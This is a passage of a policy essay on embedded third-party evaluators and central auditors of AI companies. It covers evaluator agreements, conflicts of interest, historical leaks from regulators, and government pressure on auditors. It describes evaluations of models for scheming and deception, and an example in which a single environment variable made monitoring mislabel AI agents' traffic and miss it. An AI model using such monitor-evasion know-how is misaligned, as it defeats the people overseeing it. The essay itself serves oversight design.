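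According to the anonymous sources, both companies sought strict control in negotiations until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position. Anthropic's own explanation is stronger evidence, because it confirms that the company can hold back a new firm's report. A new firm also has the most reason to please Anthropic, since it wants to become one of the evaluators Anthropic trusts. A veto is avoidable, though. Reuters saw one contract stating that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

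The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, but another source told Reuters that the information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. One example is the share of computing power a company gives to automated research, which would help the public judge how fast its models might improve.

The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An employee with a concern might not raise it with the team in front of a colleague sent to watch. A bar on whole organisations would rule out a central auditor, but a bar on individuals would still let one send a separate team to each company and compare their findings.

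### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

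| Assessor | What it assesses | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine their developer's safeguards during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to cut confidential information, including evidence |
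| METR (two assessments, the second agreed only in outline) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results; then OpenAI's monitoring | Saved versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only, from which OpenAI may ask to cut non-public information |
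| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, found by examining models' inner workings | Model internals | Some findings as the work progresses, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Like METR's earlier assessments, these test whether models obey their developer, and none covers what people at OpenAI use the models for. Apollo comes closest because it will look at internal use, but only to find models that act against OpenAI's intentions. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it could miss a secret loyalty that someone trained into a model in a different run.

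Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its users, it could tell the committee but not the public. Disputes about access or redactions go first to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives, and finally to the same committee. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, though Transluce calls it independent.

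OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but it could use the same power to keep out a troublesome evaluator, much as Enron got Carl Bass taken off its audit. Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI refuses. A similar promise about rejected staff would make the vetting harder to abuse.

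### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that three people are using an unmonitored model. Apollo could look for records that confirm this. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not publish what the engineer had said, but it could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

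The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a formal statement puts the company on record. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the claims that are hardest to prove from documents, which may include the most serious ones. A request for attestation might also reveal which employees had talked.

Employees cannot easily approach Apollo in private either. If a person not pre-approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which works when the assessors already know whom to ask but does little for an engineer who has noticed something they haven't and is afraid of being identified.

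### The three dismissals

By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which gave its other employees a reason to be careful. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what each researcher had done.

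Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR confirms that he was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said the researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

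We can't tell from these accounts who is right. In Korbak's case, a lot depends on what METR received and whether its agreement with OpenAI entitled it to that information. If Korbak passed on unrelated trade secrets, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss him. If he told METR something it needed for its investigation, the dismissal would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI was controlling its evaluator. OpenAI could let someone independent read the messages without publishing them.

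Other employees don't know the details either, so they may say less to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. A company can keep its evaluators but limit what they learn by removing the employee who answers their questions. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so it was not trying to end all contact.

### An advance, but not employee-like access

Under OpenAI's agreements, outside evaluators can now study models during training, read monitoring records and question some of the people responsible. Previously, they had mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

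Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements do not provide it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

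OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. If OpenAI now treats the accord as its standard, it may see little need to go further.

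The evaluators also accepted less access than they had asked for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo agreed to narrower access. A limited assessment may be better than none, and Apollo kept the right to explain the assessment's limits publicly, so the agreement doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had captured Apollo. It would be more worrying if Apollo's reports reached broad conclusions about OpenAI's safety that its access could not support.

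### Money, repeat work and shared connections

Some evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking payment from the company they evaluate. Transluce and its staff take none from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to an earlier report that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying Faculty and has said that evaluation should not work this way.

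An evaluator's past work with a company can create a conflict of interest even without a fee. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages similar behaviour. Apollo may be reluctant to find fault with methods it helped to test. But the two have published joint research that was awkward for OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training progresses.

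Goodfire has the most unusual conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. Its refusal counts in its favour, but the possibility of another offer could matter more to its owners than any fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks like contracting for OpenAI. That seems fair, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for it. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but the public should not rely on it as a check on OpenAI.

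*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether evaluators funded by donations are independent. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded a lot of work on AI risk. The same people have also held roles at several organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed AI grants at the charity Longview Philanthropy.

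These connections might influence what evaluators look for. If most of the money comes from people worried about models escaping control, evaluators may pay less attention to executives misusing models that work as intended. The field is also small enough that a researcher who offends one organisation may have trouble finding work at the others. However, the connections do not show that any finding was wrong, and donors who fear an AI catastrophe have little reason to want lenient reports.

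### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, tried to set minimum terms before the companies signed anything. More than 100 people signed its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, backed the letter, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

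The letter says evaluators should keep full editorial control and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on what they find. Whether Faculty meets these conditions would depend on what else Accenture does for Anthropic. The letter also says each company should embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), lists further demands for access equal to employees', a direct line to the board and legal protection from retaliation by companies.

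OpenAI's agreements meet some of these conditions but fail on access. OpenAI chose four organisations, and Apollo and Transluce have both published their main terms. The letter is also a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. Its specific bans concern ties to AI companies, so only the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts would cover shared board members and donors.

The GovAI paper by Charnock and colleagues proposes more precise limits on editing. A company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether any cut was material to its conclusions. Apollo's terms are close to this. Charnock and colleagues also want the company to publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, and then report on its progress. Transluce's published terms include no such duty, so OpenAI could change nothing in response to Transluce's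 findings.

### Telling capture from confidentiality

Ordinary confidentiality protects a particular secret for a reason the company can state. A company may reasonably hide how a training method works, or keep a security flaw secret until engineers have fixed it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay would become suspicious if it had no end date, or if it covered an executive's conduct, which hackers could not exploit.

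Redactions are harder to judge from outside because readers cannot see what was removed. A single redaction is little evidence of capture. If someone independent of the company and the evaluator compared the full and published versions of many reports, and found that the redactions mostly removed passages unfavourable to the company, that would be strong evidence.

The public can more easily see which evaluators get invited back. A company that kept dropping evaluators after harsh reports would be auditor shopping. OpenAI has not done this to METR, which it engaged again after the critical Hugging Face report. But METR may be too well known to drop without embarrassment, so how companies treat smaller evaluators would be more revealing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest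 model to a British AI safety institute. One refusal could have many explanations, but it would be hard to excuse a company that repeatedly refused to work with the strictest testers.

Self-censorship leaves fewer signs. METR admitted to some at OpenAI, but a less candid evaluator would not have mentioned it. Outsiders might find out only after an incident, if records showed that the evaluator had known of the problem and left it out of its report.

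Even an honest evaluator may miss an executive's secret project if the company keeps such projects outside the evaluator's scope. Evaluators can test whether it does by asking for the records of who uses the most capable unreleased model. Transluce could ask OpenAI for these records during its pilot, since its terms let it request more access and publish OpenAI's answer. If OpenAI refused, the public would learn that nobody outside the company had checked, though the refusal would not prove that OpenAI had anything to hide.

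## How do secrets leak from auditors and regulators?

AI companies worry that outside evaluators will leak their secrets, and the record of older regulators gives them some reason to. Staff at the US audit regulator passed its inspection plans to a firm it inspected. A tax adviser to the Australian government helped his own firm profit from what he had learned in confidence. Hackers took unpublished company results from one US agency and security-clearance files from another. Making evaluators work inside AI companies, on the companies' own machines, would block some leaks like these. It would do little to stop evaluators from passing on what they remember, and rules strict enough to prevent every leak would also stop them from warning anyone.

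### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

The PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron to inspect auditors, keeps its list of coming inspections secret so that audit firms cannot tidy their files beforehand. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. To improve its results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, among other steps. Sweet had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet moved confidential files to a personal hard drive on his last day at the PCAOB, in April 2015, and took it with him. The files included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them.

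On Sweet's first day at KPMG, David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality, and other partners questioned him about the inspections over lunch. Sweet testified that the next day Middendorf told him to remember where his pay came from. Within a couple of weeks Middendorf had the full list. KPMG had already locked nearly all of that year's audit files, so it used the list to prepare its partners for the inspectors' questions.

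Sweet's files would soon have gone out of date, but his friend Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, sent him another confidential document while he was urging KPMG to hire her. She joined KPMG that August. Her friend Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB and was furious when he missed a promotion in March 2016. Later that month he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG had already published its audit opinions on them, but its staff could still edit the supporting files for up to 45 days after publication. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks and proposed changes, while a partner told colleagues that this was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

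Thirteen names read out over the phone were enough for the cheating to work. The inspectors did not criticize how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, a long-standing weakness, and they singled out two of the doctored audits as unusually good. Once the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in six.

In early 2017 Wada passed on the next year's plans. According to the Department of Justice, he sent Holder his résumé and a preliminary list in January, and in February he texted her that he had "the grocery list", which contained 47 audits. Sweet then warned a KPMG partner of a coming inspection, and the partner, who suspected that the firm had inside information, raised concerns that reached KPMG's managers. They told the PCAOB. KPMG (2017) dates its own discovery to late February, 22 months after Sweet copied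 the files. The PCAOB's controls had not stopped a departing employee from copying files to his own drive, or kept Wada from obtaining KPMG's list when his job was to inspect a different firm. The PCAOB's *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions* reports that the board strengthened its safeguards as soon as it learned of the leak.

In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud. The judge later sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners pleaded guilty. In June 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over its illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating on internal training exams (SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019)).

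Courts later threw out all the convictions. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain property, and in December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case that an agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. In July 2023 prosecutors conceded that the same reasoning applied to the PCAOB's lists (Second Circuit, *Motion Information Statement*). The court sent the two men's cases back for dismissal that December (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). By March 2024 the other four defendants' convictions had also been thrown out, although Holder had already served eight months in prison (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024)).

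The courts ruled only that the law prosecutors had used did not cover the leak, not that the leak was harmless. Prosecutors had to drop a similar case about a banking regulator's plans for winding up failed banks. A developer's training methods have commercial value, so stealing them would be easier to prosecute as theft of property. The wire fraud law might not protect a public auditor's list of the logs it plans to examine next, so a statute creating such an auditor should make leaking that list a separate crime.

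### PwC and Australia's tax plans

Governments also share secrets with outside experts, who may work for the companies that the government wants to regulate. *PwC* (2023), a report by the Australian Senate's Finance and Public Administration References Committee, describes a leak by one such expert. Peter Collins, an international tax partner at PwC Australia, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury in December 2013. The Treasury then consulted him on planned laws to stop multinationals from avoiding Australian tax. Collins passed the plans to colleagues in Australia and overseas, who helped clients sidestep a law that took effect in January 2016. The work put about A$180 million of tax a year at risk, and one project earned PwC at least A$2.5 million.

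The Treasury relied mainly on three confidentiality agreements that Collins signed, which gave it no way to see what he told his colleagues. PwC should have kept his government work separate from its sales to clients, but Australia's Tax Practitioners Board found that the firm lacked adequate arrangements for managing conflicts of interest.

By April 2016 the Australian Taxation Office had noticed companies trying to get round the new law. It demanded documents from PwC, which withheld many by claiming legal privilege. The office found the first hints of a leak only at the end of 2017. The public learned of the affair in January 2023, more than nine years after Collins first signed. The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) barred him from registering as a tax agent for two years. In May 2023 the head of the Treasury referred the case to the police (Kennedy, *Referral to the Australian Federal Police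 of the PwC-Collins matter*), and PwC's chief executive stepped down. PwC gave the committee the names of 63 people who had received at least one email containing the confidential information, but pointed out that receiving an email did not prove wrongdoing.

The same temptation would arise whenever a central auditor asked an outside expert to help design its tests. The expert would know what the auditor planned to look for, and AI companies would pay well for that knowledge. The auditor could refuse to use anyone who also advises the companies, but there may be few other people with the skills. It could at least give each adviser a slightly different draft, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source.

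### Hackers at the SEC and the personnel office

Hackers can steal secrets from a regulator without help from an insider. EDGAR is the SEC's system for receiving and publishing company reports. Companies can send it test filings to check that a report will go through, and some of these contained real financial results. In 2016 hackers exploited a software flaw in the test system and read results before they were published. The SEC later alleged that traders had traded on the stolen information before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

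The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016. Its technicians treated it as a technical fault and fixed the flaw, and the agency did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information. It told the public the following month. The stolen files also held the personal details of two people.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept files on people whom the government had investigated for security clearances, with details of their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health. The breach it disclosed in 2015 exposed such records on 21.5 million people, the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Many people were in more than one group.

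A House of Representatives committee found that in spring 2014 OPM was watching one intruder in its network and preparing to expel him. On 7 May, a second intruder entered with a contractor's login and installed hidden software. OPM did not find the second intrusion until April 2015. The committee concluded that requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a smart card, could have delayed or prevented the theft.

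OPM had gathered the files in one place, so the attackers did not have to break into hundreds of separate agencies. A central auditor would likewise gather AI companies' secrets in one place. A spy could try to break into the auditor instead of each company separately, and would need only the least secure login among its staff and contractors.

### What could leak from an auditor of AI use

The harm from a leak would depend on what the auditor holds, and the most dangerous material is not always the easiest to take. The table gives a rough ranking.

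| What could leak | Harm (1 = worst) | Ease of removal (1 = easiest) | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 | 5 | A thief could run the model without its safeguards. A trillion parameters fill about a terabyte at one byte each, so nobody could memorise them, but a portable drive could hold them |
| Unpatched weaknesses | 2 | 2 | An attacker could use one to steal weights or escape monitoring until the company repaired it. A sentence may be enough to describe it |
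| Training methods | 3 | 3 | A rival could save months of research. An expert would remember the main ideas but not every setting |
| Audit schedule | 4 | 1 | A company could hide misconduct before the auditor looked. The secret may be only a date or a name |
| Staff and customer data | 5 | 4 | Criminals or spies could use it for fraud or blackmail. One embarrassing fact is easy to remember, but a whole database needs copying |

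Which leaked secrets matter most would depend on the threat. If a chief executive were running a private project on an unmonitored model, advance warning of the audit would help them more than a rival's training method would. Staff data would matter more to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit.

Unpatched weaknesses are the hardest secrets to guard, because they are very harmful if leaked and very easy to pass on. In an example from METR's pilot at Anthropic, Charnock and colleagues describe how changing a single setting, an environment variable, made the company's systems mislabel the traffic of AI agents, so that the monitoring missed it. Searching evaluators' bags would not stop such a leak, because an evaluator could explain the flaw from memory. The best protection is for the company to fix the flaw quickly and for as few people as possible to know about it until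 then.

### Can onsite access be safer than remote access?

A remote evaluator needs a login or key that works over the internet. Anyone who steals it, or breaks into the evaluator's network, can reach whatever the evaluator can, and leaked keys can stay valid for months. Charnock and colleagues warn that such an intruder might copy a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. They argue that the company can therefore safely show more to an evaluator who works in its building on its computers and never connects from outside. The OPM theft supports their argument, since the intruder came in through a contractor's remote login.

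Most of the argument concerns hackers, but Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator working on site will see more than one working remotely, including things nobody meant to show. Evaluators may overhear conversations, and staff may tell them things they have not told their managers. The cases above make it easier to judge the proposed protections against a careless or dishonest evaluator.

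Company devices that block copying to personal hard drives would have stopped Sweet from filling one, but they would not have stopped Wada's phone call. Least-privilege access might have prevented the call, because it gives people only what their current task requires, and Wada no longer inspected KPMG. But if an AI auditor's evaluators could open only the records for an approved task, they could not follow an odd entry in a usage log to an executive's project that nobody had thought to list.

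An activity log could have shown Sweet copying files from an internal database shortly before he left. But somebody would have had to read it in time, ideally prompted by an automatic alert for large downloads by people who have resigned.

Limits on notes have a good precedent in patent lawsuits, where experts read an opponent's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office and take no copies away. But an auditor's notes are also evidence. If an evaluator leaves with only a conclusion and the company later deletes the records, nobody can show that the conclusion was right. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company's lawyers could review the notes or that the parties could place them in escrow with a neutral third party. Escrow is much better when the auditor is investigating the company's leaders, because lawyers who answer to those leaders should not choose which evidence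 survives.

Vetting can reveal debts, foreign ties or past dishonesty, but not a grudge that forms later. Wada had worked at the PCAOB for four years before it passed him over for promotion. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that he was looking for a job at KPMG while he leaked, and Sweet and Holder had both gone to work there. A cooling-off period would have helped. If Sweet had been made to wait a year before joining KPMG, his list of inspections for 2015 would have been worthless, though his knowledge of how the PCAOB chose its targets might still have been useful. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and industry.

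All these measures let a company learn what its auditor is investigating, a problem that Charnock and colleagues do not resolve. They suggest that companies could monitor what evaluators do and screen whatever they take out. KPMG relied on three PCAOB insiders to find out where inspectors would look, but an AI company could find out from its own activity log. An executive with a secret project might see an evaluator search for the users of an unreleased model and have days to invent an explanation. Someone outside the company could keep the log instead, and alert the company's security staff only to signs of theft, such as a bulk download.

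Onsite work also protects a central auditor less well than an evaluator who studies one company. The raw records can stay in each company's building, but the auditor has to bring some information back to its headquarters to compare companies. If it brings back full reports describing every weakness, it creates a central store of secrets like OPM's. It could instead bring back only a few figures, such as how many people use each company's strongest model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, onsite and under a stricter agreement. Techniques that let an auditor check records without reading them could further reduce what it holds at headquarters.

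Deeper technical access lets auditors give better assurance but increases the security risk, and no arrangement removes this trade-off. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds it even when a company audits itself. But the risk should be compared with the one companies already accept from their own researchers, who know the training methods better than any outside auditor and many of whom can leave for a rival. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator under strong restrictions, including a temporary ban on joining competitors, could in some respects be less of a threat than an employee. That seems right for trade secrets but is less clear for unpatched weaknesses, because an evaluator hired to find them may know of more than most employees do.

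### When secrecy stops a warning

Strict secrecy also did harm in the PwC case. By the end of 2017 the tax office suspected Collins, who was leaking government plans, but secrecy rules meant to protect taxpayers' information prevented it from giving the Treasury specifics. It expressed only general concerns, and on 19 February 2018 Collins signed a third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

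An AI evaluator could end up in the tax office's position. Charnock and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements and exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before publication. These might persuade nervous companies to take part. But if an evaluator discovered that three people had sole use of a company's most powerful model and had switched off its monitoring, an agreement with no exceptions would allow it to tell only the company. The chief executive may be one of the three, and could then end the assessment.

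Such an agreement needs an exception for protected whistleblowing, which differs from a leak because a law or contract authorises it in advance. The exception typically covers a person who reasonably believes they have found serious wrongdoing or danger and reports it to someone with the power to investigate, and their employer may not punish them for it. In the example, the evaluator could tell a legislative committee or a regulator how many people use the model and that its monitoring is off, without revealing weights, training methods or security flaws. Wada, by contrast, secretly passed information to the firm under inspection while hoping for a job there.

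Good intentions do not protect every disclosure. An evaluator who published a company's unrepaired flaws to expose its carelessness would also help attackers. Going to a journalist after officials have ignored a warning is a harder case, because it may be the only way left to alert the public, but many whistleblower laws protect reports to the press less firmly than reports to the authorities. OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed shows what happens when the limits on disclosure are unclear, since one of them regarded his contact with METR as part of his job. A written list of who may receive which information would leave less room for such disputes.

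Reporting concerns inside a company sometimes works. The KPMG partner who grew suspicious in 2017 ended a scheme that the regulator had missed. A whistleblower alleged that KPMG's separate Australian firm had misused confidential client information to win audit contracts, but legal documents show that the firm was advised to take no further action, according to Tse's *KPMG legally advised that ‘no further action was needed’* (2026). Australia's corporate regulator opened a formal investigation into three partners over the allegations in June 2026 (Tuoi Tre News' *KPMG Australia faces probe by corporate regulator* (2026)). The firm also confirmed that staff had passed sensitive information about the telecoms company Optus to a team bidding to audit its rival Telstra, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026).

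Evaluators would therefore need a way to report concerns that bypasses both the company and their own managers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but evaluators normally work for another organization, so the auditor's founding law or contracts would have to give them equivalent protection. Whoever receives the reports would also need clearance to see secret material and the right to inspect the company's logs, so that they could check an accusation without asking the evaluator to take evidence off-site.

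## What can a government do to an auditor?

A government can take an auditor's information, steer what it reports, or choose its people and budget. The United States has done versions of all three to inspectors and testers, sometimes for respectable reasons. In the 1990s its intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. In 2026 the administration dropped the new head of its AI testing centre within days and halted the centre's reports on models, at least for a time.

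### The inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq often seemed to know where the inspectors were going, and hid the evidence before they arrived. UNSCOM wanted to eavesdrop on the security units hiding it but lacked the equipment, so it turned to governments. According to Time, the inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks. The United States supplied scanners too, and the operation began in February 1996, according to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum.

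On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this work to learn about Saddam Hussein's own security services. The information had reportedly helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product, and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that the administration also confirmed installing interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. The administration gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepts that concerned weapons, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime.

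In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. A Washington Post report of 2 March claimed that they also hid antennas in the equipment, without UNSCOM's agreement, which picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units (summarised in Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's search for banned weapons. Butler, his predecessor and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about the antennas. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

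The inspections had already stopped before these reports appeared. Iraq barred the inspectors in August 1998, and the remaining UN staff left just before the December air strikes. But the reports made it harder to send anyone back. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and at the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced it. A UN panel had advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. By September 2002 Iraqi officials could cite what American officials had admitted, and they were still calling inspectors spies, according to a Washington Post article quoted by the media watchdog FAIR.

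An AI auditor might need similar help, including secure servers, staff with security clearances and software that can search millions of log entries. An intelligence agency could lend it all of these, but could then keep a copy of everything and give the auditor only the part it had asked for. Officials already have a channel to the companies through the White House accord, because the director of national intelligence chairs the accord's task force. The auditor could accept expert advice from an agency with little risk, but it should own and inspect any equipment that handles the logs.

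### Court orders and secrecy orders

A government can also openly compel disclosure of information, and so can private people suing a company. In 2019 a data breach at the bank Capital One exposed the details of 106 million applicants, according to The National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate such incidents. After the breach it hired a law firm and signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work but report to the lawyers. US courts usually protect documents prepared because of a lawsuit, and Capital One argued that this protection covered Mandiant's report.

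In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing the bank. A lawsuit was plainly a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, but the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have written much the same report without one, and it could not. Mandiant's old and new agreements with the bank covered the same services. The bank made its first payment to Mandiant from money it had classed as a "business critical" expense, and it had shared the report with its regulators, its outside auditor and dozens of employees.

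Routine audits of internal AI use would probably fail the same test, because the auditor would write its reports whether or not anybody sued. A dismissed researcher, a rival alleging theft or a government department could ask a court for the reports. In some earlier cases, a company ran an ordinary investigation and a separate one for its lawyers, and courts protected the one for the lawyers. An AI auditor could copy this arrangement, but its frankest findings might then end up in the protected version, which the public and regulators could not use. A better remedy would be a law that protects raw logs from disclosure in lawsuits, except in cases about the auditor's own misconduct.

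Capital One knew about the demand and could contest it before two judges. But some government demands forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer information from internet companies, banks and credit-reporting companies, and can add a gag order, according to the digital rights group EFF. In 2015 Congress changed how courts review these gags, banned the use of the letters for bulk collection and let recipients publish the extent to which they had to comply (Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*). It also required the FBI to set up reviews of old gags and end those that no longer served their purpose.

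National security letters probably would not cover an auditor's logs, because the law limits them to certain businesses and kinds of record. But Congress could create a similar power that did cover them. If the government used it to secretly demand the names of everyone with access to each company's strongest model, the companies would have the most reason to object but would not know about the demand. The auditor could contest it, but would have to spend its own money defending other people's secrets. The auditor's next report would look normal, so employees and legislators would have no reason to ask questions. If a president wanted exclusive use of a powerful model, the list would show which company to approach and which staff to bypass.

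The auditor could leave the raw logs with the companies, so that the government would have to demand them from the companies, which have a reason to fight the demand. The law could also let the auditor publish how many secret demands it receives and describe each one to a bipartisan committee.

### A testing centre under pressure

The US government's AI testing centre shows how officials can pressure a public body without passing a law. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do. It does not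 inspect companies' internal use of AI, so it is far from a central auditor, but a public auditor could face the same pressures.

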